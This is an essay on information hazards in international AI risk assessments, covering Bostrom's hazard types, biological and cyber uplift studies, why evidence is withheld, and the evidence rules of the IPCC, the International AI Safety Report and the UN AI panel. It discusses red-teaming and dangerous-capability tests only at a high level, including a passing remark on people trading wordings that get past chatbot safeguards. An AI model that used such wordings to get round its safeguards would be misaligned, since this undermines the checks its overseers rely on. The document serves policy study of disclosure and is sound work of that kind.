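# Information hazards in international assessments of AI risk: using and publishing evidence that cannot be fully disclosed

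## What information hazards are and why they trouble open assessment

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such hazards pose a difficulty for international scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), in which experts from many countries review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm may follow, so that governments have a common account to work from. Readers trust these reports largely because they can trace claims back to published sources. They cannot do this for all the evidence on AI risk, because some of it, especially on biological weapons and cyberattacks, would help attackers if published in full, and states and companies keep other parts secret for their own reasons.

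Suppose a panel must judge whether a new AI model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so the panel relies on a test in which the model answers specialists' questions about the laboratory work and graders compare its answers with a key. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers should report such tests, includes an invented example. The question asks for a detailed protocol for altering a pathogen, whose name is blacked out. The high-scoring answer is printed without four steps of the protocol (about 600 words) and roughly 450 words on containment. Readers still learn that the question is near the middle of the test in difficulty and that its level of detail is typical.

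With steps removed from the published answer, readers cannot tell whether it deserved its score or whether those steps are the ones novices fail at in practice. The panel's finding depends on both. But if the answer did deserve its score, publishing it in full would give readers working instructions. The test is good evidence because it resembles the real task, which also makes it dangerous to publish.

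### Bostrom's definition and four of his types

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true "information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information is true, correcting the record cannot remove the risk. Information can also be a hazard before it spreads. An answer key on a panel member's laptop is one, since someone may steal or leak it. Bostrom catalogues harms but expressly does not compare them with the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not determine whether it should be published.

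Bostrom first sorts information hazards by how the information is communicated. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the code for a burglar alarm or, in his example, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The answer key in the panel's test is also a data hazard.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a capable person can work them out. A cook who hears that the restaurant next door thickens its soup with stale bread does not need the recipe. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. Idea hazards affect more of an assessment than the answer key. A finding that novices with a certain model got past a certain step contains no laboratory method, but an attacker could learn from it which tool to try and what to try it on.

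An *attention hazard* can arise even when all the information is already public. A map of a coast may show hundreds of beaches, but a magazine that names the emptiest one will draw people to it. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of options and must search for the promising ones, so pointing to a few of them shortens the search. He concludes that the better a society focuses its defensive discussion on its worst weaknesses, the more useful that discussion becomes to an enemy. This is awkward for a body whose job is to tell governments which risks deserve attention.

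The *template hazard* covers what people pick up by copying an example. An apprentice may adopt a master's way of laying out the workbench without either of them mentioning it. Bostrom's examples are firms that imitate a competitor's organisation and people who follow a bad role model. The idea doesn't fit AI assessment exactly, but a fully worked threat scenario, with the type of attacker, the means and the order of steps, could serve as a template for a plan even if every step were vague.

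Secrecy carries a hazard too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the subject is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, a panel that blacks out one paragraph in a chapter shows readers which topic it considers sensitive.

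### Uplift and the tests that measure it

*Uplift* is the amount by which an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. Much of what a model can explain about pathogens is also on the internet, so a biological uplift study gives one group a model and the internet, gives another group the internet alone, and sets both the same task. In a hypothetical study where 20 in 100 people succeed without the model and 35 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

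Researchers rarely test AI assistance on actual weapons work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that doing so, or publishing the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often substitute similar but harmless work, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. This removes much of the hazard but makes the results harder to interpret, because someone has to judge how far success with a harmless bacterium carries over to a dangerous one.

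Bengio and colleagues report that early uplift studies found little or no effect, but those studies had few, possibly unrepresentative, participants and tested models that newer ones soon overtook. A later trial found that models without the usual safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran that trial and described it in its own *model report*, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. McCaslin and colleagues say that such a trial may be worth less if third parties cannot scrutinise its methodology. A panel at the start of 2026 therefore had to take the most worrying result available largely on trust.

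*Cyber uplift* is the same quantity for attacks on computers, meaning how much faster or further someone gets in finding and exploiting software flaws. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a sense of the scale for defenders. After Mozilla used advanced models on its Firefox browser, monthly security fixes rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. A count of fixes is safe to publish, but the details of an unfixed flaw are a clear data hazard. That danger shrinks as users install the repair, whereas a method for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades because there is no equivalent repair.

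Uplift studies are one kind of *dangerous capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. Another kind is red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful behaviour. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, are common in model reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers two on laboratory troubleshooting. The first is about virology and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Beam testers used only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images, on which human experts scored 21.1%. The second concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Its scores are more relevant to the panel's question, but its list of topics could be an attention hazard even with the answers removed.

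Any such score also depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outside testers who built better software around certain models and found greater cyber ability than pre-release tests had measured. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers also explain how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and that explanation can contain details a developer would rather not publish.

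Developers run many of these evaluations themselves. Government AI security or safety institutes run others, often with access that the public lacks. Some are run by specialist contractors and academics, who may have to work with whatever version of a model is commercially available. The members of the United Nations panel write that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. An assessment body is even further removed from the models, because it reviews evidence and does not run tests.

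### Four reasons for withholding evidence

Information hazards take their name from the risk that published information will be misused. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators of chemical and biological risk report their results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues would leave out details such as ways of acquiring chemical or biological weapons, critical parts of an attack and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

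State classification is legally binding, so an official may not release a classified document even if they think it harmless. A state may classify a fact less to hide the fact itself than to protect how it was learned. According to Bengio and colleagues, data on biological and chemical risk are often classified, particularly where states themselves use AI. Classification is a serious problem for an international body because one government does not have to accept another's security clearances.

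Commercial secrecy protects a company from what Bostrom calls the *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that another firm obtains the information that gives the company its advantage. Disclosing a developer's elicitation methods can create this risk, because the techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities may also bring out its profitable ones.

Test secrecy protects the validity of scores rather than guarding against attackers or rivals, so a test on harmless school chemistry needs it as much as one on nerve agents. Models learn from text that developers gather in bulk, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a later model may have memorised them, and its score no longer measures ability. The United Nations panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private for this reason.

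| Reason for withholding | Whom publication would hurt | What could bring the evidence out |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Possible victims of an attack | Cutting the dangerous details, showing the rest to vetted readers, or waiting for a fix where one is possible |
| State classification | The state that holds the information | Declassification, or readers whom that state has cleared |
| Commercial secrecy | The company | A legal duty to disclose, a confidentiality agreement, or delay until the secret is stale |
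| Keeping tests unseen by models | Whoever relies on later test scores | Publishing questions after their last use, or showing current ones to people who keep them offline |

Addressing one reason for withholding evidence does little to address the others. A confidentiality agreement may satisfy a company's lawyers without making a classified file any more accessible. Test questions can be published once they are no longer used, unless they concern weapons, since those are just as dangerous after they are retired. Several reasons can also apply to the same document. A developer's private benchmark on pathogens may be hazardous, commercially valuable and useless as a test once public, and a panel that has dealt with one of these objections will still face the other two.

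The holder of the evidence usually also states the reason for withholding it, and can give one reason to hide another. The rules do not always prevent this. McCaslin and colleagues group security risks and proprietary methods under a single heading of sensitive disclosures, and let developers omit both kinds if an independent party sees the material and vouches for it. A reader may then be unable to tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. A developer with a badly made test has some incentive to cite misuse, which is the most respectable of the four reasons and the hardest to dispute without seeing the material.

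The cases of deliberate concealment that McCaslin and colleagues describe come from other industries, so they do not show that any AI developer has done this. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases make it plausible that AI companies have a similar motive. McCaslin and colleagues also describe AI companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores on ordinary benchmarks, and think similar problems might reach safety testing in future.

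Outsiders can roughly check, without seeing anything secret, whether misuse risk explains why a report omits details. Publishing the number of questions in a test, the graders' qualifications, how often the graders agreed and how the testers recruited the human comparison group would neither teach anyone to make a pathogen nor spoil the test for later models. McCaslin and colleagues find that model reports frequently omit basic details of method. Where the missing details are of this harmless kind, misuse risk cannot explain the omission.

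### The assessment bodies, and the contrast with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, is the usual model for scientific advice to governments. Its authors assess the existing literature on climate change without doing new research for the panel, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government commissioned the report, and its science ministry, DSIT, published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the second edition,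 but the writers had full discretion over its content. Some organisations involved in the report are close to the withheld evidence. The UK AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a wider membership. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it originated in a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. Its 40 members, no more than two of any one nationality, serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report. The panel's remit covers only non-military uses of AI, so it avoids some classified questions but far from all of them, because pathogens and software flaws interest both armies and criminals.

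The network of government institutes that test advanced AI models began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, so the network produces evidence more than it reviews it.

Climate science rarely meets the problem that these AI bodies face. Most of its raw material, such as temperature records, ice cores, satellite measurements and the output of climate models, is public, and publishing it does not help anyone cause harm. One exception was the record of Arctic sea ice thickness that American submarines collected for decades during the Cold War, much of which the US Navy did not release until the 1990s. The navy was protecting the movements of its submarines, and it could release the ice data once it had addressed that concern. Publishing climate measurements also does not change the climate, whereas publishing a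 test for AI models can raise the next model's score. And the people who collect climate data mostly work for universities and public agencies rather than for companies that sell what is being measured.

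## Setting the rule on what evidence may be used

An assessment body should settle its rule on evidence before its authors start reading. If it waits until a company offers a confidential result, people will argue for a loose or strict rule depending on whether they want that result in the report. The IPCC has a detailed written rule to borrow from. It is useful for AI, even though climate science has few secrets, because it lets authors cite sources the public cannot see.

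### The IPCC's rule

The IPCC (2013) sets out its rule in Appendix A to its governing principles, mostly in a short annex on the use of literature. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but they then take on extra responsibility for the source's quality. Blogs, social media and broadcasts are unacceptable sources, and newspapers and magazines generally are too. "Personal communications of scientific results" are also unacceptable, so an author cannot cite results that a colleague has told her privately. According to *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, most of the literature in the assessments has already passed a journal's review, although the quality of such review varies.

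A well-known mistake shows why it matters where a source got its information. The IPCC's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article based on an interview with a scientist. Each step made the claim look better supported, but no peer-reviewed study supported it. The IPCC acknowledged the error in 2010.

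The annex has a separate procedure for information that is "not publicly or commercially available". An author who wants to use it must send the full reference and a copy to the Technical Support Unit, the staff who assist the working group. While the draft is under review, the working group's co-chairs give the source to any reviewer who asks. The source goes into the report's reference list like any other, and the secretariat keeps the copy after publication. The main text of Appendix A also requires the use of unpublished material to be "fully justified".

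The secretariat keeps the copy so that the IPCC can deal with later complaints. The IPCC's error protocol covers factual mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. If the authors deny that there is a mistake, the complaint can go to a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" on its website. The committee could hardly judge whether a source supported a sentence if only the company that wrote the source had a copy.

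The IPCC's rule therefore allows sources that aren't public, provided that reviewers can read a copy and the secretariat can retrieve it years later. This works well for an obscure source, such as an unpublished technical report from a meteorological office, but badly for a dangerous one. The IPCC tries to recruit "as wide a group of experts as possible" to review its drafts, and the annex makes no exception for sensitive material. Reviewers receive the drafts in confidence, but that is little protection for the answer key to a test on pathogens. A company would also hesitate to share a document that any reviewer, including a competitor's employee, could request.

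An AI body could still adopt most of the procedure. The reference list and the duty to justify an unpublished source involve little risk, since a reference can usually name a document without revealing its contents. It would be harder to give all reviewers access and to keep the archive, which would turn a small secretariat into a store of hazardous documents.

### How the two AI bodies choose their evidence

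The International AI Safety Report has a looser rule. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition as a synthesis of existing research that draws on scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence "published before December 2025". This evidence need not be peer-reviewed, and they cite many companies' documents about their own models. In their table of AI systems, the reference numbers for company documents on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry an asterisk, while the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, does not. The asterisks are a modest but useful way to show readers where a claim depends on industry. The edition also includes forecasts and scenarios that the team developed with outside organisations. Between editions, the team issues shorter "key updates", and it published two in late 2025.

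The cut-off date only partly settles what evidence may be used, because companies often publish their conclusions without the evidence for them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The releases and safeguards are public, but the companies hold most of the test results that led to them, so the writers are using the companies' precautions as a weak substitute for the results. A company may fail to rule out a risk because its model is dangerous, because its tests are poor or because it is unusually careful, and its announcement would be the same in each case.

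The evidence on cyberattacks is better. To show what AI systems can do, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Their evidence of how attackers actually use AI comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can observe how people use their products. These analyses will tend to miss attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside monitored environments. When an analysis reports that criminals use a particular company's model, that is partly because the company was looking for such use.

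Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. They are less sure about biological weapons, where they find it difficult to assess how far material barriers, such as obtaining equipment and ingredients, still hold people back. They also mention the classification of data on biological risk and developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary. Other evidence may be missing because nobody has gathered it yet. More research would fill that gap, but it would not make available a result that a company already has in its files.

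The UN panel has a similar practice and a narrower remit, which the United Nations describes as synthesising and analysing existing research. The preliminary report of July 2026 has 386 references, including journal articles, preprints (papers posted before peer review), company web pages, consultancy reports and news stories. The IPCC would not accept some of these, such as the Reuters story cited for the speed at which ChatGPT gained users and the Associated Press story cited for a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Neither choice seems unreasonable, since a news agency is a fair source for the existence of a lawsuit. But the report contains no general statement of which sources are good enough for which claims.

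Lack of time was probably part of the reason, since the panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce the report. The IPCC ordinarily allows at least six weeks for its first round of review and at least eight for its second, which together is longer than the panel had for the whole report. The panel presents the report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts. A United Nations (2026) press release gives 2027 as the date of the panel's first comprehensive report.

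The United Nations panel reaches almost no conclusion on biological and chemical weapons. In its preliminary report, it lists malicious use by non-state actors among the areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It does not explain how much of this uncertainty comes from missing research and how much from withheld evidence. The panel knows that evidence can be withheld, since it complains elsewhere that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If it identified which gaps were due to withheld evidence, governments would know whether to fund research or request documents.

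The panel's mandate rules out more evidence. General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits the panel to non-military matters, and the panel reads this as also excluding malicious chemical and biological use to the extent that it concerns the military domain. This boundary is not easy to apply. If a defence laboratory studied whether a chatbot helps untrained people with laboratory work, the result would bear directly on terrorism, which the panel may consider. But the laboratory could call the study military research, and the panel would then have trouble using it even if the state declassified it. The panel also plans shorter thematic briefs. Its open-ended list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety, governance instruments and several sectors such as space and financial markets, but not biological or cyber misuse.

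Neither body describes a procedure for handling confidential evidence, such as a result that a company offers in confidence. Bengio and colleagues' account of their process covers the writing team and several groups of reviewers but doesn't mention sources that only some of them may see. The UN panel's preliminary report and the FAQ on the panel don't mention a procedure for confidential evidence either. The bodies may have internal arrangements that these documents don't describe.

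This matters even if both bodies use only published sources. UK AI Security Institute staff in the Safety Report's secretariat, and the companies that review the report's drafts, may know of unpublished results. A company reviewer could object that a sentence overstates a risk because of a test she cannot discuss, and the writers would have to decide whether to change the sentence on her word. There is no sign that this has happened. Under the IPCC's procedures, her comment and the writers' response would appear online after the report was published. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, which can raise the same problem. If an expert's unpublished information changes a member's mind, readers will not be able to tell from the reference list.

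### Tracing the UN panel's claims about cyber capabilities

A box in the UN panel's preliminary report shows what readers can and cannot check when the sources are public. It covers the newest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it names Anthropic, the maker of Claude Mythos Preview, as the developer of the latest example. Only one of the box's five bulleted findings, the one about Mozilla's Firefox browser, has a cited source.

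| Finding in the box | Source the box gives | Who could confirm it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | None | OpenBSD's maintainers, for the flaw itself |
| A model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times | None | FFmpeg's maintainers for the flaw, and whoever ran the tools for the count |
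| A model turned publicly known flaws in Linux into reliable attacks | None | A tester who can run the attacks on an isolated machine |
| Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose to 423 in April 2026 | Mozilla | Mozilla, which published the count |
| Preview models succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks in CyberGym, an academic test | None | Anyone with access to the models |

The findings without a source most likely come from Anthropic, because the box introduces them just after mentioning the company's Mythos model and citing the announcement of Project Glasswing, its programme for using its models to secure important software. As presented, they are developer-only claims. They could still be true, since OpenBSD's maintainers would dispute a report of a nonexistent flaw within days. The panel doesn't give readers this reassurance, though it could have done so by citing the maintainers' own notice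 of the repair.

Mozilla, an affected party, knows how many security bugs it fixed because its own staff fixed them, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number. But the panel handles the number loosely. It describes the jump from 20 or 30 fixes a month to 423 as a 1,000% surge, while its own figures give an increase of between about 1,300% and 2,000%. It also calls this the rate of "vulnerability discovery", although Mozilla counted fixes. That count does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited, or how many Mozilla would have found with the same effort and an older model.

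A government institute can test how much human help a model needs to find software flaws, which neither the developer's announcement nor the affected party's records will settle. When OpenBSD's maintainers receive a report of a flaw, they can see that the flaw is real, but they can't see whether a model found it unaided or an engineer spent two weeks steering the model towards it. The panel writes that the models found flaws "autonomously", which is the most important word in the box for assessing risk, because an attacker who needs no expert help is a much greater danger. An outside tester can check this claim by running the model and recording how much help it gets. The UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months before the panel's report. The evaluation did not need to confirm the OpenBSD story to be relevant, but the panel's five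 findings do not refer to it.

So the three kinds of source confirm different parts of the same claim, and a rule on evidence should require authors to state which part they have confirmed. According to the United Nations press release on the report's launch, the UN's digital envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called its findings on the unequal spread of AI's benefits "independently verified". That description does not yet fit most of the box on cyber capabilities. The material involved was all public, so the box's weakness has little to do with secrecy.

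The IPCC's rule would not have fixed this problem. The panel's source for the Firefox count is an article on Mozilla Hacks, Mozilla's blog for software developers, and the IPCC does not accept blogs. A formal report by Anthropic on its own model would count as an industry report, which IPCC authors may use if they check its quality. An AI body that copied the IPCC's annex word for word could therefore lose Mozilla's account and keep Anthropic's. The IPCC excluded blogs because they are usually a poor source on the climate, but a browser maker's blog is about as good a source as there is on the number of bugs in its browser.

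### Three possible rules

The simplest rule allows only public literature. Readers of any nationality can then look up every source, and the body holds no confidential evidence that could be stolen. Open sources are especially valuable to the UN panel because it has only 40 members. More than 150 UN member states have no national on it, and they have little reason to accept a finding based on evidence that only the panel has seen. The rule also makes it harder for companies to influence findings through the results they choose to share. If a company could show the panel selected results in private, it might shape a finding without readers noticing the selection. Published results may be selective too, but readers can at least criticise them.

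The objection to using only public evidence is that developers also choose what becomes public. The rule leaves their influence in place and excludes only the evidence that they or a government decided not to release. If the most worrying results are also the most dangerous to publish, the body will tend to understate the risk. It could also overstate the risk if a company publicises an alarming result that makes its model look powerful but does not disclose failed attempts to repeat it.

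A stricter version of the rule, limited to peer-reviewed literature, would add delay. The UN panel reports that the 2026 preview models succeeded on 83.1% of CyberGym's tasks, compared with 22.6% for the best models a year earlier. Authors who relied on a paper with year-old results would have reported little more than a quarter of the current score. Peer review would improve confidence in the old number, but would not make it more relevant to a government deciding about the new models. The delay alone seems to make the peer-reviewed version unsuitable for claims about current capabilities, although it may suit slower-moving questions, such as how much practice a laboratory technique requires.

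A second rule would also allow *attested summaries*. Someone outside the company examines the withheld evidence and signs a public statement of what they saw and concluded, and the body cites that statement. In the biological case, the panel could learn that a specialist had read the full answers and agreed with the scores, without any member reading a protocol for altering a pathogen. The body would not need security clearances or a vault, and its archive would be harmless because the secretariat would store only the statement while the holder kept the evidence.

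The main drawback of an attestation is that readers have to trust the person who signs it. They would need to know who paid her, who chose the documents she saw and what she asked for but did not get. An attestation can also be accurate but nearly useless. If a specialist confirms only that graders followed the company's scoring guide, readers still don't know whether the guide was any good. Few people have both the expertise and the access to write one. A government institute may be the best-placed candidate, but the UK institute also helps to run the Safety Report, so its attestations would come from inside the organisation that has to weigh them. The body could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by leaving the decision to writers with no tie to the institute.

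Under the third rule, authors could read the original confidential results, probably under confidentiality agreements or security clearances, and base findings on them. This would let them catch errors that are visible only in the originals. In the OpenBSD example, a reader of the complete record of the model's run could see each point at which a person intervened. A group that saw confidential results from several companies could also notice that the companies' tests were not comparable, which an attester who visits one company would miss. It is also uncomfortable for a body whose findings may affect how governments treat a dangerous technology to decline to look at better evidence that it knows exists.

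This rule damages trust the most. The public would have to accept conclusions because of who reached them, which is what open assessment was meant to avoid. The rule would also divide the body. The UN panel's members include nationals of the United States, China and Russia, and it is hard to imagine any of those governments opening classified files to all 40 members. If only some members read the evidence, the others must either endorse a finding they cannot examine or withhold their agreement for that reason. The United Nations presents the panel as a way to make access to information more equal between countries and to give its assessments to all member states at the same time. That would be harder to believe if members took classified knowledge home from some meetings and not others.

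The right choice partly depends on the kind of evidence. In cybersecurity, a body that accepts only public sources will often get the details of a flaw a few months late, after it has been fixed. In the meantime, the body can mark the claim as developer-only, and the developer can publish a code that readers can later use to check that its account has not changed. Waiting helps much less in biology, where a public-only rule permanently excludes some of the most important evidence. Attested summaries look like the best compromise there. Full use of confidential evidence is harder to justify for either body at present, since neither has published a procedure for handling it.

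Whichever rule a body adopts, it could apply the IPCC's documentation requirements to each important claim. It would list the source, explain why it used any unpublished source, and state whether the claim rests on the developer alone, on an affected party or on an outside test. None of this requires access to secrets. The UN panel could have done it for the box on cyber capabilities with a handful of extra references.

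### Separate assessments with separate rules

One could also avoid choosing a single rule. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). They worried that the peer-review standards of a body like the IPCC would exclude current information, much of which is proprietary, but that a body that relaxed those standards would lose some of the authority that makes governments listen. They concluded that no single process could do everything and proposed running several assessments side by side, with a broad UN report that involves member states and a separate, faster report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI.

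The argument is persuasive but incomplete. A government that distrusts confidential evidence could rely on the public report, while one that needs an early warning could read the faster report and accept more uncertainty. Any disagreement between the two would be informative, because it would suggest that the withheld or unreviewed evidence supported a different conclusion. But governments could pick whichever report suited them, whereas with a single report, a minister who disliked the conclusion would at least have to argue against it.

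Something close to the proposed pair now exists, as the Safety Report concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and the UN panel covers a much broader range of subjects. But the argument depended most on the two having different rules on evidence, and their rules are similar. Both draw on published evidence and accept work without peer review, and neither describes a way to use confidential results. They are also not very independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two more of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for several of its main points, including the warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A claim that appears in both documents may therefore rest on the same piece of evidence.

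The two bodies would have to adopt different rules deliberately to get the benefit that Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had in mind. The UN panel has the stronger reason to keep to public sources, because it answers to every member state. The Safety Report's writers could more easily try attested summaries, since they have full discretion over the content and already work with people who know the institutes and companies that hold the evidence. They would then need attesters from outside the UK institute, or at least a second attester from another country.

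## Deciding which details are too dangerous to publish

After an assessment body has settled which evidence it may use, it still has to decide how much of that evidence to publish. It should decide this detail by detail, because a single study usually contains both harmless and dangerous information. The number of participants in an uplift study is harmless, but the graders' answer key may be close to a set of instructions for making a weapon. Treating the whole study as sensitive would keep the number of participants from readers without making anyone safer than withholding the answer key alone.

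The body can ask five questions about each detail:

1. Who could use it to do harm?
2. What could those people already find without it?
3. How much work would it save them?
4. How many defenders need it, and could the body reach them privately?
5. How long will it stay dangerous?

Depending on the answers, the body publishes the detail, generalises it by printing a vaguer version, delays it until a stated event, or restricts it to particular readers. The questions come from three models of disclosure that share many variables, although one is about weaknesses in computer systems, one about AI research and one about biology.

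### Three models of when disclosure helps attackers

Computer security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire, an American law professor, reconciled the two slogans in 2004 with two variables that together give four cases. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers by alerting them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The second is how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it.

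| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: publish |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

Swire predicts that secrecy will work for an army, which knows who its own defenders are and can order them to act. He expects disclosure to work better when a system has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to make a repair. This is why the fourth question matters. If the only people who need a detail work at a dozen companies that make DNA to order, the body can write to them, but if they work at thousands of hospitals, it probably has to publish.

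In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argued that secrecy loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. Hackers can do all three to a firewall that thousands of companies use. Swire illustrated the point with a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but not the friends he warns.

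In a study of AI and biology, secrecy about why an attempt at laboratory work failed is likely to last much longer than secrecy about a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. People can try thousands of wordings on a public chatbot and post the ones that work, so hiding one gains little time. A failed laboratory attempt takes money and weeks of effort, often without revealing what went wrong, and a would-be terrorist cannot easily ask strangers about it.

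Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied this kind of reasoning to published research, mainly in AI. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. They ask the same about defenders, along with how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists and how hard it would be to spread. They conclude that the people who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who these people are depends on the form of the publication, since a scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups, while ready-made code helps less capable ones. An international assessment has to make technical findings clear to ministers, which also makes the findings clear to less capable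 attackers.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this argument, because every group could make it. They suggest asking which decision the whole field should adopt. So in answering the second question, the body should consider what attackers can find today and ignore guesses about what others will publish later.

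Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively predict that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't just stop recognising each other by voice. They consider only the effects on security, though, and leave out the other benefits of openness. For an assessment body, the largest of these is that readers can check its work.

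Dangerous projects in biology usually need several pieces of knowledge, which Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, which may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. They also consider whether information can replace something else that attackers lack, such as money or equipment, and whether the hazard will grow as techniques become cheaper. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they usually favour caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

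Lewis and colleagues predict that whether a fact is safe to publish will depend on who the plausible attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know or can rediscover anything easy, so publishing it adds little risk. If they are numerous and unskilled, having to make even an easy discovery may stop many of them. Uplift studies are about unskilled people, so the body has to ask whether a novice would find the fact and recognise its importance, not just whether it is somewhere on the internet.

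None of the three models produces a score. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that Swire's model is only semi-mathematical, because it ranks its variables as high or low without assigning numbers. The five questions have the same limitation. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about how much work a detail saves, but they would know which question they disagreed on.

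### When delay works

Delaying publication works well for ordinary software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many users receive it automatically. A body that waits a few months can then publish details that few attackers can still use. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This finding supports withholding details at first, but it offers little evidence on whether they should stay secret after the flaw is fixed.

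The argument fails for systems that nobody updates. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a flaw in the mechanical locks of large buildings. Someone with the key to one door could use the flaw to work out the master key to all of them. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective fix except giving up master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Waiting six months to publish would only have delayed the danger by about six months. The same is true of a flaw in an old factory controller or hospital device that its owner will never update. An assessment can leave out the description of the flaw and still warn owners that such equipment is unsafe, so that they disconnect or replace it.

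Biology looks more like the locks, so setting a release date for a method of making a pathogen only postpones the harm, and may even increase it. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous if the techniques needed to use it become much cheaper, so a method that an amateur can't use today could be usable by the time it is published.

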